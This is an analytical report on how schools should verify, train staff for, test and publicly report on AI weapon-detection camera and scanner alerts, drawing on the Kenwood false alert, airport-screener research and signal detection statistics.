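Suppose staff would notice 20% of guns on their own, through a bulge in a jacket or a student's odd behaviour, but only 15% once they trust the cameras. With software on a quarter of the cameras (*d* = 4.5%), the school finds about 19% of guns, slightly fewer than before. With software on every camera (*d* = 18%), it finds about 30%. A small loss of attention can therefore cancel the benefit of a system with poor coverage, but only a large loss would cancel the benefit of a good system. The drop from 20% to 15% is invented, and critics and vendors would need to measure the real one.

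In the flight experiment, students with a computer missed more of the events it didn't announce than students without one, which supports the critics. They also did no better with the joystick and found the work just as difficult, so the computer didn't free their attention for other things, which vendors hope automated alerts will do in schools. In the vendors' favor, every student was responsible for watching the gauges from the start, whereas most schools have nobody whose job is to watch the cameras.

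Scanners divert staff more directly, because somebody has to stand at the door and search bags. The loss depends on where those people would otherwise be. Riedman says that shootings are most common at dismissal, so a guard who searches bags at 8 a.m. may still be free to watch the parking lot in the afternoon. But if the school cuts the afternoon patrol to staff the morning searches, it has fewer guards on patrol when shootings are most common.

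People can also notice trouble that neither kind of system is designed to detect. Henin told WPLN News that he saw the other student in the Antioch cafeteria, thought he needed support and decided to help him. He did not know about the gun. An adult who had noticed the same thing a few minutes earlier might have had time to speak to the student or call for help while the gun was still hidden from the cameras.

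## Who should check alerts, and what training they need

At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers mistook a bag of chips for a gun. The district's safety office corrected them, but the principal then reported the alert anyway. A district that buys camera software has to choose which of these people decides whether to act on an alert, and train the others for their smaller roles.

Nobody seems to have compared the possible arrangements for checking alerts in a controlled study. The evidence from schools consists of a Maryland survey, company statements and one official's remark in the trade press. The evidence on training comes from airports and laboratories.

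### Where to check a camera alert

The entries for speed in this table rest on company claims and on one evening at Kenwood.

| | Vendor's centre | District security office | Staff in the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with images | Potentially the most | A lot in a large district | Very little |
| Speed | Seconds, according to the companies | One to two minutes at Kenwood | Depends on who is free |
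| Local knowledge | Only what the school sends | Some, and it can phone | The most |
| After hours | Round the clock | Needs evening and weekend shifts | Often nobody |
| Independence from the vendor | None | High | High |
| Accountability | Mainly through the contract | Named public officials | Public employees with other jobs |

A vendor's centre makes most sense for a small district. Meade USD 226 in Kansas, which ZeroEyes (2026) announced as a customer in June, has about 350 students and 40 staff. Keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 full-time jobs. In the Maryland Center for School Safety's interim report, *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), one district put the average cost of a full-time employee at $82,000. At that rate, one seat would cost about $344,000 a year, not counting holiday cover.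 In the same report, one district's camera software licences and subscriptions cost $2,000 to $5,000 a year, depending on the scale and the monitoring the vendor provides.

In *The importance of incorporating AI detection into school environments*, an interview with Goode, Vincent Martinez of ZeroEyes tells schools to avoid systems that "place the burden of verification onto school staff". This is good advice where the only person available to check alerts is a principal with other duties. Martinez also says that companies that outsource human checking, or do none, miss guns or raise frequent false alerts. He gives no figures to support this, and ZeroEyes' own in-house reviewers confirmed a false alert in which a clarinet was mistaken for a gun.

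The vendor can probably check alerts fastest. In February, ZeroEyes (2026) was still advertising a time of three to five seconds, but in its June announcement it wrote "often in a matter of seconds", which is more realistic.

The district office sees far more alerts than any one school, but few of them may show a gun. The Kenwood students' lawyer puts Baltimore County's false alerts at 12 a day. At that rate, the district office sees about 2,160 in a 180-day school year, and staff at each of the 165 schools see about 13 on average. If one alert in 200 showed a gun, as in the earlier illustration, the office would see about 11 guns a year and a principal would see one every 15 years.

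A vendor sees more alerts in total, but each reviewer learns only from the ones they handle. Suppose a company served 20 districts like Baltimore County with 20 reviewers, and one reviewer looked at each alert. Each reviewer would see 2,160 alerts a year, the same number as the district's own staff. A company that advertises its experience should say how many alerts each reviewer handles and how often the reviewer finds out what the object was.

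In Maryland, where four of the 24 school systems use camera-based detection, district offices usually check the alerts. District reviewers can learn which schools have a rifle team and which coaches they can reach by phone in the evening. The same few reviewers can also train together with the police and dispatchers they will call. A district that checks its own alerts learns how often the software is wrong, while one whose vendor filters them sees only the alerts the vendor passes on. The Baltimore Banner reports that Baltimore County's three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert ends in 2027, so county officials can use their own record of cancelled alerts in negotiations.

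The Maryland Center for School Safety says several people receive and follow up on each camera alert "for redundancy". That protects a school if one reviewer is away from the phone, but at Kenwood an extra recipient restarted a response that the reviewers had stopped. A district could get the same protection by naming one reviewer on duty and a backup who receives the alert only if the reviewer doesn't open it within, say, 20 seconds.

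Unlike remote reviewers, staff in the building can walk outside and look. But whoever goes may be walking towards a gun, and may have far to go. Trinity Catholic School in Arkansas has one full-time security officer for a campus of more than 20 acres, according to ZeroEyes. The officer is also unlikely to be there at seven in the evening.

It is easiest to hold someone accountable when one named person decides. Parents can question a district official at a school board meeting, but they may never learn who reviewed the picture at a vendor's centre. Each of the many defendants Simpson lists in the Kenwood lawsuit can blame someone else involved in the alert.

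For a large district, the best arrangement is probably a small district team that decides on each alert, phones the school for facts the picture doesn't show, and hands over to the vendor during hours it can't cover. Small districts could share a regional team or use the vendor at all hours. The school would still need to give the vendor its calendar and a phone number that somebody answers. In each case, the principal can supply information, but the reviewers remain responsible for the decision.

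### The neighbouring district

SecurityInfoWatch reported in August 2026 that a district near Baltimore County uses the same system and has had no false alert as severe as Kenwood's. A security official there attributes the difference to sending alerts to trained security staff instead of building principals. The article does not name the official or the district.

The explanation is plausible, but the district's record is weak evidence for it, because incidents like Kenwood's are rare everywhere. Suppose Baltimore County had one such incident in 3,000 alerts. A neighbouring district with the same risk per alert and only 500 alerts would have an 85% chance of no incidents, whoever received the alerts. It would need about 9,000 alerts without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than one in 3,000. The article doesn't say how many alerts the district has had.

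The two districts may also differ in how many cameras run the software, how many alerts Omnilert's staff remove first, and whether anyone monitors the cameras after football practice. The official has a reason to present the program favourably, and "that severity" does not rule out milder false alerts. A record without false alerts also can't show whether staff have cancelled an alert for a real gun.

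Baltimore County sent its alerts to trained security staff too, and they judged the Kenwood picture correctly within two minutes. If the official's account is right, the difference was that Baltimore County also sent the alerts to principals. The Kenwood timeline is better evidence against alerting principals than the neighbour's clean record, because it shows how the extra message led to the police response.

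### What each person has to practise

Maryland districts told the Maryland Center for School Safety that initial training on detection systems lasts between one hour and one day. The vendor usually provides it, and existing staff then train newcomers, who may pick up their bad habits. In Baltimore County, the Inspector General found only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. Trump warns schools against assuming that one vendor session will keep staff competent.

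Verifiers need the most practice with pictures, which should come from the district's own cameras and include staged guns and the harmless objects that have caused alerts before. Verifiers also have to learn the district's threshold for calling the police, and when to phone the school or open a second camera. They need to practise telling the police how sure they are.

A principal needs to know who decides, how to tell whether an alert is still open, and what to do in the meantime, but doesn't need to become good at recognising guns in pictures. Practice could be a test message on an ordinary afternoon and a cancellation two minutes later, after which the safety office checks that the principal has seen both. It should sometimes come in the evening, and it should include a cancellation that the principal has reason to doubt, so that they practise challenging the reviewers through the right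 channel.

Staff won't get this practice in their daily work. CENTEGIX's Ron Self told SecurityInfoWatch that districts should ask whether staff will use a safety system every day. His company's alert platform meets that standard, since 99% of its more than 346,000 alerts in the 2025–26 school year concerned everyday emergencies such as medical events. But a principal who gets 13 camera alerts a year, nearly all already cancelled, has very little chance to learn from them.

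The Maryland Center for School Safety recommends training entrance staff on the whole procedure from the alarm to its resolution, including how to speak to the student and how to search discreetly. Trump also recommends covering de-escalation and the limits of the equipment. To practice searching and speaking to the student, staff need a real bag and a person playing the student. In one exercise, the backpack could have a laptop at the top and an inert weapon underneath, to teach the searcher to continue after finding the laptop. In another, the student could refuse the search.

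Some Maryland districts fear that staff will be reluctant to search students. Teachers have some reason to be reluctant, because their contracts generally don't include this work. The report also predicts that staff who do it only occasionally will be less vigilant and less consistent. A school that uses teachers should at least train the substitutes before they work at the door. If it can't, it should close a lane that day.

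School resource officers' training should cover which legal standard applies when they search a student. The Supreme Court held in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) that school officials can search a student on reasonable suspicion, without the probable cause that police usually need, but it left open what standard applies when officials act with the police. Maryland districts are also unsure whether staff or police should do secondary searches. The district's lawyers should settle the legal question before an alert comes in. Officers also have to practise asking the safety office for an alert's status before passing the alert on, and repeating any doubt in the original message.

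A dispatcher's training can be short because it covers only a few questions, including whether the caller saw a gun or a picture of one, whether anyone has reviewed the alert, and what the reviewer decided. Dispatchers must then give officers the answers without turning "a camera may have seen a gun" into "a person with a gun". Taylor's experiment with mistaken dispatch reports shows why they should rehearse the wording. They should practice with a real radio and real patrol officers, since officers may miss the second half of a message over the air even if it is clear on paper.

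### Why a presentation doesn't train the eye

Verifiers have to learn which details distinguish a phone from a pistol in an image patch of 45 by 45 pixels. People learn such distinctions by judging many examples and finding out whether they were right. A presentation can explain that the software makes mistakes and list the objects it mistakes for weapons, but verifiers who remember all of this may still be unable to tell a phone from a pistol at that size.

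A verifier who escalates a harmless object, such as a clarinet, will hear about the mistake after the police find it, but if the verifier cancels an alert for a real gun and nobody fires it, probably nobody will ever know. With 11 guns a year and a verifier who recognises 95% of them, that would happen about once every two years. Because verifiers hear only about their needless escalations, experience may teach them to cancel more readily, even if they never get better at recognising guns.

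Practice images fix this because the trainer knows which ones show guns. A verifier who judged 40 images a week for 36 weeks, half of them showing guns, would see 720 images of guns in a school year and learn whether each judgment was correct. Each weekly session might take 15 minutes. The harmless images should show objects easily mistaken for guns, because easier ones would teach the verifier little.

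Half the practice images show guns, but hardly any real alerts do, so a verifier could come to expect guns too often. The trainer can correct for this by scoring misses and false escalations according to how serious the district considers each error. The verifier then practises judging how sure to be before escalating an alert, as well as recognising guns.

Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) responded to the Kenwood incident by adding reminders about Omnilert alerts to its annual scenario-based safety training. This suits principals, whose problem was mostly procedural. Whether it helps will depend on whether they practice handling a cancelled alert in the scenario or only hear about one.

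### What training does for airport screeners

The European Union's 2015 implementing regulation on aviation security requires X-ray operators to complete at least six hours of image recognition training and testing every six months, unless they get equivalent training on the job. The image library must contain at least 1,000 images of at least 250 threat articles, photographed from different angles. Over two years, a screener would complete at least 24 hours, while a school employee in Maryland might have had only one morning of training from the vendor.

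In the laboratory study *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), Jason McCarley, Arthur Kramer and colleagues recorded volunteers' eye movements as they searched X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. With practice, the volunteers became faster and more accurate. The whole gain in accuracy came from recognising the knife once they looked at it, as they got no better at moving their eyes to it. Performance dropped when the researchers introduced knives of unfamiliar shapes.

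This is encouraging for camera alerts, because the software has already marked the object and the verifier only has to recognise it. But the drop with unfamiliar knives suggests that small training sets are risky. A verifier who practised on the same 50 pictures would learn those pictures, and might be no better at recognising an object that wasn't in them, such as an umbrella.

In *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of x-ray screeners*, Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter (2007) tested a training program on working screeners that adjusted its difficulty to each person. The researchers measured the results with computer tests and at the checkpoint, and found that screeners improved on both practised and new threats. These screeners did better with new objects than McCarley's volunteers, possibly because their training included a wider range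 of threats. Schwaninger's group also develops such training software, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

The checkpoint measurements came from threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, a message immediately says it was artificial, and if the screener clears the bag, the message says what they missed. Screeners therefore get feedback on misses during their ordinary work, and they see weapons more often than they would in passengers' bags alone.

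Seeing threats more often can make people more willing to report them. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop laboratory volunteers from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did help, and the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare and volunteers got no feedback. But the practice worked by making volunteers report targets on less evidence, and the same change in a school verifier would cause more false escalations as well as fewer misses. The new airport screeners described earlier also did better after a block with frequent threats, which is some evidence that such practice helps people training for a real security job.

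A district office or vendor could copy threat image projection by adding staged gun pictures to its reviewers' queue. With 2,160 alerts a year, one staged picture every two school days would raise the share of alerts that show a gun from 0.5% to about 4.5%. The system would have to tell reviewers that a picture was a test before any message reached the police or the school, because otherwise the training would cause the very harm it was meant to prevent. The staged pictures would also need to come from the school's own cameras, so that reviewers couldn't recognise a test by an unfamiliar hallway.

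None of this would work for a principal who gets 13 alerts a year. The airport evidence is also of little use for judging hand searches of backpacks, which depend on touch, thoroughness and dealing with the student. It applies to entrance staff only at schools that X-ray bags, and those schools could buy the airport training more or less as it is. Camera verifiers would also probably benefit less from training than airport screeners do, because screeners have to learn what a bomb looks like on an X-ray, whereas most adults know the shape of a pistol. Verifiers often struggle because the picture contains too little detail. Practice can't fix that, but it could teach them to recognise such a picture and ask for another view.

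### What laws and guidance require

State lawmakers have paid more attention to buying the equipment than to the people who respond to its alerts. Georgia's *House Bill 1023* would have required public schools to use weapon detection systems at every main entrance from January 2028. The bill passed the House but died on April 2, 2026, according to BillTrack50. The site's summary describes which doors the bill covered and which grants could pay for the systems, but mentions no training or standard for checking alerts. South Carolina and Rhode Island legislators proposed similar mandates.

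One objection to the Georgia bill was the cost of staff. Supporters said that districts could use existing safety grants, but Blad cites an assistant superintendent in Cobb County who said many had already committed those grants to school police. The Maryland report estimates that each entrance needs two to four staff at busy times. A mandate that funds only the machines would therefore push many schools towards using teachers with an hour's training.

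Maryland's interim report tells legislators that every alert from these systems "requires human verification", but this doesn't bind districts or set a standard for the verifier's skill. The state's AI Ready Schools Act (Maryland General Assembly, *Senate Bill 720*), in force since June 1, 2026, may do more. The BayNet's *From AI In Schools To Immigration Enforcement, New Maryland Laws Take Effect* reports that schools will have 120 days after the state issues its guidance to adopt matching policies and name an AI coordinator. The act also orders a rubric for evaluating AI tools that school systems select. If the state applies the rubric to gun detection software, it could ask districts how they train their reviewers. The act's staff development provisions are for educators and school leaders, and could easily exclude security staff.

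In an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to provide human oversight and adequate operator training for AI uses with serious effects on people. The memorandum doesn't apply to school districts, though a state could borrow its wording. ZeroEyes also points to its designation under the SAFETY Act, a federal program for anti-terrorism technology. Martinez told Goode that such validation is independent proof that a product works for school safety. The Department of Homeland Security considers a product's effectiveness, but the program's main purpose is to limit sellers' liability after a terrorist attack. A school can't learn from the designation how often reviewers mistake an instrument for a rifle.

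Industry guidance is voluntary. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, published its first school security standard within the past year and is already revising it, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Daniel Young of the risk-assessment company Circadian Risk wants a national index of how many schools meet the standard's basic requirements. This would be better than assuming that schools comply, but a school could meet a requirement to train the people who verify its alerts by giving them a one-hour presentation.

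### Whether requiring a human helps

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and argues that the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies then make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt, and let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

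Parts of the Kenwood case fit his argument closely. The superintendent could reassure parents that a human has to verify a threat before police respond. According to The Baltimore Banner, school officials said Omnilert had worked as intended because, in their view, its job was to pass a doubtful object to a person. By that definition, almost no false alert counts as a software failure. Much of the criticism then fell on a principal whose training the district couldn't document.

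The best reply to evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is that human reviewers do screen out false weapons alerts. Baltimore County's staff have dismissed more than 99% of thousands of alerts. If the students' lawyer is right that there are 12 false alerts a day, software that called the police automatically would have sent officers to a county school a dozen times a day expecting a gun. Much of the evidence of poor oversight also comes from harder judgements, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can check the answer at the time. Someone reviewing a weapons alert can often find out within a minute whether the object is a gun.

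Green could answer that the 99% figure shows how much the software depends on correction, and that nobody knows how many alerts about real guns the reviewers would cancel. Both are fair reasons to doubt that the whole system is good enough to buy, but they don't show that it would be better without the reviewers. Green doesn't propose removing people either. He wants agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt a tool, and to submit that evidence for public review and approval.

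A state could do this through its grants. Kansas paid for Meade's software through a firearm detection grant program run by the attorney general's office. A program like that could require each applicant to name who will decide on alerts at every hour the cameras are monitored, and to publish how those people performed on a set of difficult pictures. A vendor's reviewers would have to take the same test as a district's.

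## Testing whether a school's staff can do it

A district has to stage weapons itself to get the evidence of working oversight that Green asks for, because real weapons are too rare in schools to supply it. If one alert in 200 shows a gun, a district office that checks 2,160 alerts a year would take more than five years to see 60 guns, and it might never learn about the guns in alerts that its reviewers cancelled.

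Most published tests of weapons screening come from government laboratories and federal buildings. Texas also audits how well its schools keep intruders out. None of these tested how school staff respond to a weapons alert, so a district would have to adapt them.

### What to measure

| Task | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Share of gun images recognised | A verifier who escalates everything scores 100% |
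| Judge | Share of harmless images cleared | A verifier who cancels everything scores 100% |
| Decide | Time from alert to decision | A good average can hide a few very slow decisions |
| Tell others | Time until every recipient knows of a cancellation | A delivered message may be unread |
| Act | Share of searches that find the cause of the alert | A guard may blame the first metal object in the bag |

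The decision time should start when the system sends the alert, because an alert that sits unread on a phone delays the response as much as a slow judgement does.

Kenwood shows why a district needs to time the cancellation separately. The reviewers canceled the alert in about two minutes, but by the principal's account in The Banner, she didn't notice the cancellation until at least 17 minutes later. If the other 14 recipients had all read it within a minute, the average delay would have been only about two minutes, so the district should report the time for the last recipient.

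After a search, a guard should count the cause of the alert as found only if the student and the bag go through the scanner without another alert. Even then, this is a weak measure of how well guards find weapons, since nearly every alert has a harmless cause. Only a test with a planted object can show how often guards miss something.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy can rank a verifier who misses every gun above one who recognises almost all of them. Suppose five of 1,000 alerts show real guns. A verifier who cancels every alert is right 995 times, or 99.5%, while one who recognises 95% of guns and clears 98% of harmless images is right only about 980 times.

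Signal detection theory, which Darker and colleagues applied to camera operators, avoids this by scoring how well a verifier tells guns from other objects (sensitivity, which is unrelated to a scanner's sensitivity setting) separately from how readily the verifier answers "gun" (the criterion). The theory assumes that each picture looks gun-like to some degree, and that the verifier answers "gun" whenever a picture passes some cut-off. Guns look more gun-like on average, but some other objects look more gun-like than some guns.

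Let *H* be the share of guns that the verifier recognises, and *F* the share of harmless images that the verifier wrongly calls guns. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", and response tendency, *c*, are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

For the verifier above, *H* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.02, so *z*(*H*) is 1.645 and *z*(*F*) is −2.054. This gives a *d′* of 3.70 and a *c* of 0.20. A *d′* of zero would mean the verifier couldn't tell guns from harmless objects. A positive *c* means the verifier is biased towards answering "not a gun". The table compares this verifier, A, with two others.

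| Verifier | Guns recognised | Harmless images called guns | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2% | 3.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 98% | 5% | 3.70 | −0.20 |
| C | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

A and B are equally good at recognising guns, but B escalates more readily. The district only has to tell them which threshold it wants, since neither needs more practice with pictures. A's threshold is better if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false escalation, because A's errors are then as bad as about 45 false escalations per 1,000 alerts, compared with about 60 for B. B's threshold becomes better once a miss is more than 199 times as bad.

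C, by contrast, needs practice or better pictures. If the district told C to escalate more readily until C recognised 95% of guns, C would also escalate about 20% of harmless images, or 199 in every 1,000 alerts.

The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, because *z* is infinite at 100%. A common remedy is to add half a correct answer and half a wrong one to each group of images. With this correction, a short test can't show that anyone is very good, because the number of images limits the highest possible score. A verifier who makes no mistakes on ten guns and ten harmless objects gets a *d′* of 3.38, which is lower than A's. With 60 of each, a perfect score gives 4.80.

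### How many tests are enough

If a verifier's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Tests | Limit after no misses | Limit after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
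| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A verifier who recognises all 60 guns in a test may still miss one gun in 20. To lower that possible miss rate to one in 100, the verifier would have to recognise every gun in a test of about 300.

However, a district that demanded a perfect score on 300 guns would reject about 95% of verifiers whose true miss rate is 1%. It could allow one miss and keep the same limit on the miss rate by using 473 guns. It should set the number of guns and permitted misses in advance, because someone who keeps testing until a verifier passes will eventually pass a poor one.

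The tests also have to be independent. Sixty pictures of one replica in one hallway are closer to one test repeated 60 times than to 60 separate tests. Suppose the 60 pictures come from ten scenes, six from each, and a verifier's errors within a scene have a correlation of 0.5. The pictures then provide only about as much information as 17 independent tests, and a verifier with a perfect score could still plausibly have a miss rate of 16%.

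Pooling the results of several people causes a similar problem. If three reviewers judge 100 guns each, the district has 300 answers in total but only 100 from each person. If two of them do very well, the pooled result could hide the fact that the third misses one gun in ten, which matters because that reviewer may work the evening shift alone.

Harmless images are much easier to collect, because real alerts supply them. Showing that staff wrongly escalate no more than 0.1% of harmless images would take about 3,000 of them with no mistakes. At 12 a day, Baltimore County's office would see that many in less than a year and a half. The district needs staged images mainly to measure misses.

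### What published tests cover

Most published tests cover only the machine. *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (Paulter, 2003) sets out a standard for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. A robotic positioner moves replica weapons, sealed in blocks, through the detector, which must alarm in 50 consecutive trials. The detector must also stay silent in at least 20 of 25 trials with harmless items. Paulter describes the first requirement as a detection probability of 100%, but 50 successes in a row are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

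The standard also includes a field test that a school could copy. A tester who carries no other metal walks through three times, at different speeds, with each replica and then with each harmless item. Three handgun replicas give about nine passes, and nine successes can't rule out a miss rate of 28%. The harmless items are coins, a belt buckle, glasses, keys, a cigarette pack and a watch, so a school would need to add a laptop.

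The standards organisation ASTM has a newer specification for these detectors, *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022). It covers technical performance, and ASTM encourages users to add requirements from their own operations. A school could add one for how guards resolve alerts. In 2001, ASTM withdrew its guide to selecting, training and supervising screening staff, according to the list of standards for its *Subcommittee F12.60 on Controlled Access Security, Search, and Screening Equipment*. Most of the current standards on that list concern equipment.

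Researchers at NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, have been replacing human testers with robots because a person's height, build, speed and path can change the alarm signal. They found that a robot could test a machine against the baseline standard by carrying six objects along one path at one speed. This makes comparisons between machines fairer, but it removes the variation that a school's scanner and guards face every morning.

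In tests described in *Federal Protective Service* (2025), investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to enter 14 federal buildings with a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife in a bag. Contract guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests. With so few tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 71%, and GAO didn't choose the buildings at random. But guards also missed the item in about half of 488 tests that the Federal Protective Service ran itself, which is much stronger evidence.

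Over the same four years, the guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items. A school might likewise publicise the weapons its guards have found, but those guards could still be missing half of what people try to bring in. The tested guards' real miss rate may have been lower than in the tests, because visitors who forget about a pocketknife are probably easier to catch than investigators.

The Federal Protective Service learned less from its tests than it could have. It gave "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, but some of the written descriptions pointed to faulty equipment, poor secondary searches, or guards who found an item and didn't notify officials. Staff recorded similar results as a pass in one test and a failure in another, and contractors sometimes assigned retraining unrelated to the mistake. A school that records only "guard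 missed object" would also have trouble choosing a remedy.

Texas has the nearest equivalent in schools. Inspectors make unannounced visits to see whether they can get into a campus, and they score it on a standard rubric, according to the Texas Education Agency. They must notify the superintendent at least seven days beforehand and report afterwards to the superintendent and the district's safety committee (Texas Education Agency, 2024). A district could arrange test alerts the same way, so that someone in charge knows about the test but the person being tested doesn't.

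In the 2022–23 Texas audits, inspectors failed to get into 95.6% of 7,200 campuses, according to Campus Safety's *Texas Releases 2022-2023 School Intruder Detection Audit Results* (2023). Where they did get in, nobody stopped them 53.5% of the time. The first figure depends largely on locked doors, and the second on whether staff noticed and challenged a stranger. A district that reported only the first would seem to have alert staff when it mostly had good locks. A weapons test should likewise score the scanner and the guard separately.

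### A programme of tests

A district should start with image sets, because they are cheap and involve no students. Security staff can record the images on the school's own cameras while the building is empty, using inert replicas and harmless objects that have caused alerts before. The same people should carry the replicas and the harmless objects in the same places, so that verifiers can't use the person or the background to tell them apart. Before recording, the district should warn the police and disconnect the software's live alerts. An adult should guard each entrance so that nobody walks in and mistakes a person carrying a replica for a gunman.

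The school's own cameras matter because their pictures may be poor. ZeroEyes' software works with most digital cameras of at least 720p resolution, according to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*. In a 720p image, an object that fills 0.1% of the frame is about 30 pixels on a side, compared with 45 in the sharper image described earlier. Verifiers who did well on sharp pictures might do much worse on these.

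Verifiers should record how confident they are before learning the answer. The district should also keep the test images separate from the practice images, or the results will partly measure memory. An image test can include hundreds of guns, but verifiers know they are being tested and expect to see many guns, so the test can't show how they would do on an ordinary day.

Unannounced test alerts are the next step because they arrive among real alerts. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when. One test gun every two school days would give the office 90 tests a year. If three reviewers split them evenly, each gets 30 a year, so reaching 60 takes two years and reaching 300 takes ten. The district therefore needs the image sets to test each reviewer many times, and the unannounced alerts to check whether performance holds up when guns are rare.

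A test alert must not be able to reach the police, whatever the reviewer does. The software should block every outgoing message from the alert and tell the reviewer it was a test as soon as they decide. The reviewer might still call the police, so an observer should sit nearby, and dispatchers should have the test's number and a way to confirm it. The observer should stop the test if a real alert arrives.

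Hawaii's false missile warning of January 2018 shows what can happen without such a block. The state's emergency agency meant to run an internal exercise, but an employee thought the threat was real and sent the warning. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* says that the employee failed to hear or understand that it was a test, and that the agency didn't require a second person to confirm a warning. The agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, and the confusion lasted 38 minutes. A school's test should not depend on everyone having heard that it is an exercise.

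Supervised entrance tests measure the search itself. An adult, never a student, carries a sealed test block that sets off the scanner but nobody could mistake for a gun. The school resource officer and local police should know the time and the tester's name, and a supervisor should stand close enough to end the test with an agreed word. The supervisor records whether the scanner alerted, whether the guard stopped the right person, whether the guard found the block, and, if any step failed, what went wrong.

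These tests would measure the share of flagged objects that guards then find, which no school has published. Even a fairly large test gives only a rough answer. If guards found 42 of 60 flagged blocks, or 70%, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 81%. In the earlier example, a higher scanner setting was worth having only if guards found more than about 71%, so 60 tests wouldn't settle whether to use it. The district could still learn whether guards do much worse in the last ten minutes before the bell. Trump points out that many schools screen carefully at morning arrival and less carefully at evening events, so the tests should cover both.

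Once staff can do the separate tasks, the district can run a full communication drill. The reviewers, the principal, the school resource officer, a dispatcher and a patrol officer pass on a made-up alert. The reviewers should then cancel it, in one drill before anyone calls the police and in another after the dispatcher has pretended to send officers. The supervisor notes when each person acknowledges the cancellation and compares the final wording with the first message, to see whether "possible gun" has become "person with a gun".

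The drill should use a separate radio channel, with no students present, no real dispatch and no drawn weapons. Every message should begin with "exercise". After the Hawaii alert, the Federal Communications Commission advised emergency workers to stop using the phrase "This is not a drill" in exercises, according to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). The drill can show that a cancellation reaches a patrol officer, but not whether an officer driving fast towards a school takes it in.

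No safe test reproduces real fear. A guard who finds a sealed block knows at once that it is harmless, and may calmly follow a plan that they would forget if they found a loaded pistol. A district should not make the test more realistic by surprising staff with a convincing replica, because a guard could be hurt trying to grab it and an armed officer could shoot the tester. The district will have to learn how fear affects staff from real incidents, by interviewing them promptly and comparing their accounts with the video.

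The last part is to review the logs regularly. They should record who handled each alert, when, how confident they were and what the object was. Such a log could have shown whether the scanner at Kalamazoo Central alerted to the student's gun. GAO found that the Federal Protective Service couldn't use its tracking system to identify the guards on duty during the covert tests, so a school should also check that its log records who was at the door.

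For camera alerts, a second person should recheck every alert the reviewers cancelled. Checking all 2,160 at ten seconds each takes only six hours. A sample of 300 would not be enough, because even if it contained no guns, up to 1% of the cancelled alerts could still show one. That is about 21 alerts, more than the 11 guns the office would expect to see in a year. The second person will still miss guns that the picture doesn't show clearly, and the logs don't record guns that never caused an alert.

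### What a district should publish

Juan Gilbert, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, told Undark that he had "no idea" what schools do after a false positive or what resources they use. A district could answer him, and let parents judge its staff, by publishing these figures every year:

- the number of alerts, how many staff cancelled or escalated, and what each escalated alert turned out to be
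- the number of gun images and harmless images in the tests, and how many of each the verifiers judged correctly
- the median decision time and the slowest one in ten
- the longest time anyone took to acknowledge a cancellation in each drill
- the number of entrance tests in which the scanner alerted, and in how many of those the guard found the object
- the share of everyday searches that ended with a second scan and no alert
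- the hours when cameras were sending alerts and nobody was on duty to check them
- what the district changed after each kind of failure

The district should give counts as well as percentages, since "100% of guns recognised" means little if the test included only ten guns. It should also report image tests and unannounced alerts separately, because combining them would let hundreds of easy image answers hide a poor result on the few realistic alerts.

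Some officials will object that publishing failures helps attackers. That is a good reason to leave out scanner settings, the results for each entrance and the objects that guards missed, but a weaker reason to withhold district-wide totals. GAO removed sensitive details from its report on federal guards but still told the public that the guards had missed about half the test items. Trump likewise argues that a school can be open about the general limits of its screening without revealing sensitive configurations.

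Publication also gives the district a reason to make its tests easy, for example by using only images of large, well-lit pistols. Someone outside the district and the vendor should therefore choose the images and run some of the entrance tests. Trump also recommends independent reviews, though he has a financial interest because he sells them. A state agency could test many districts at a lower cost. If it used the same difficult images everywhere, parents could compare a vendor's reviewers with a district's own.
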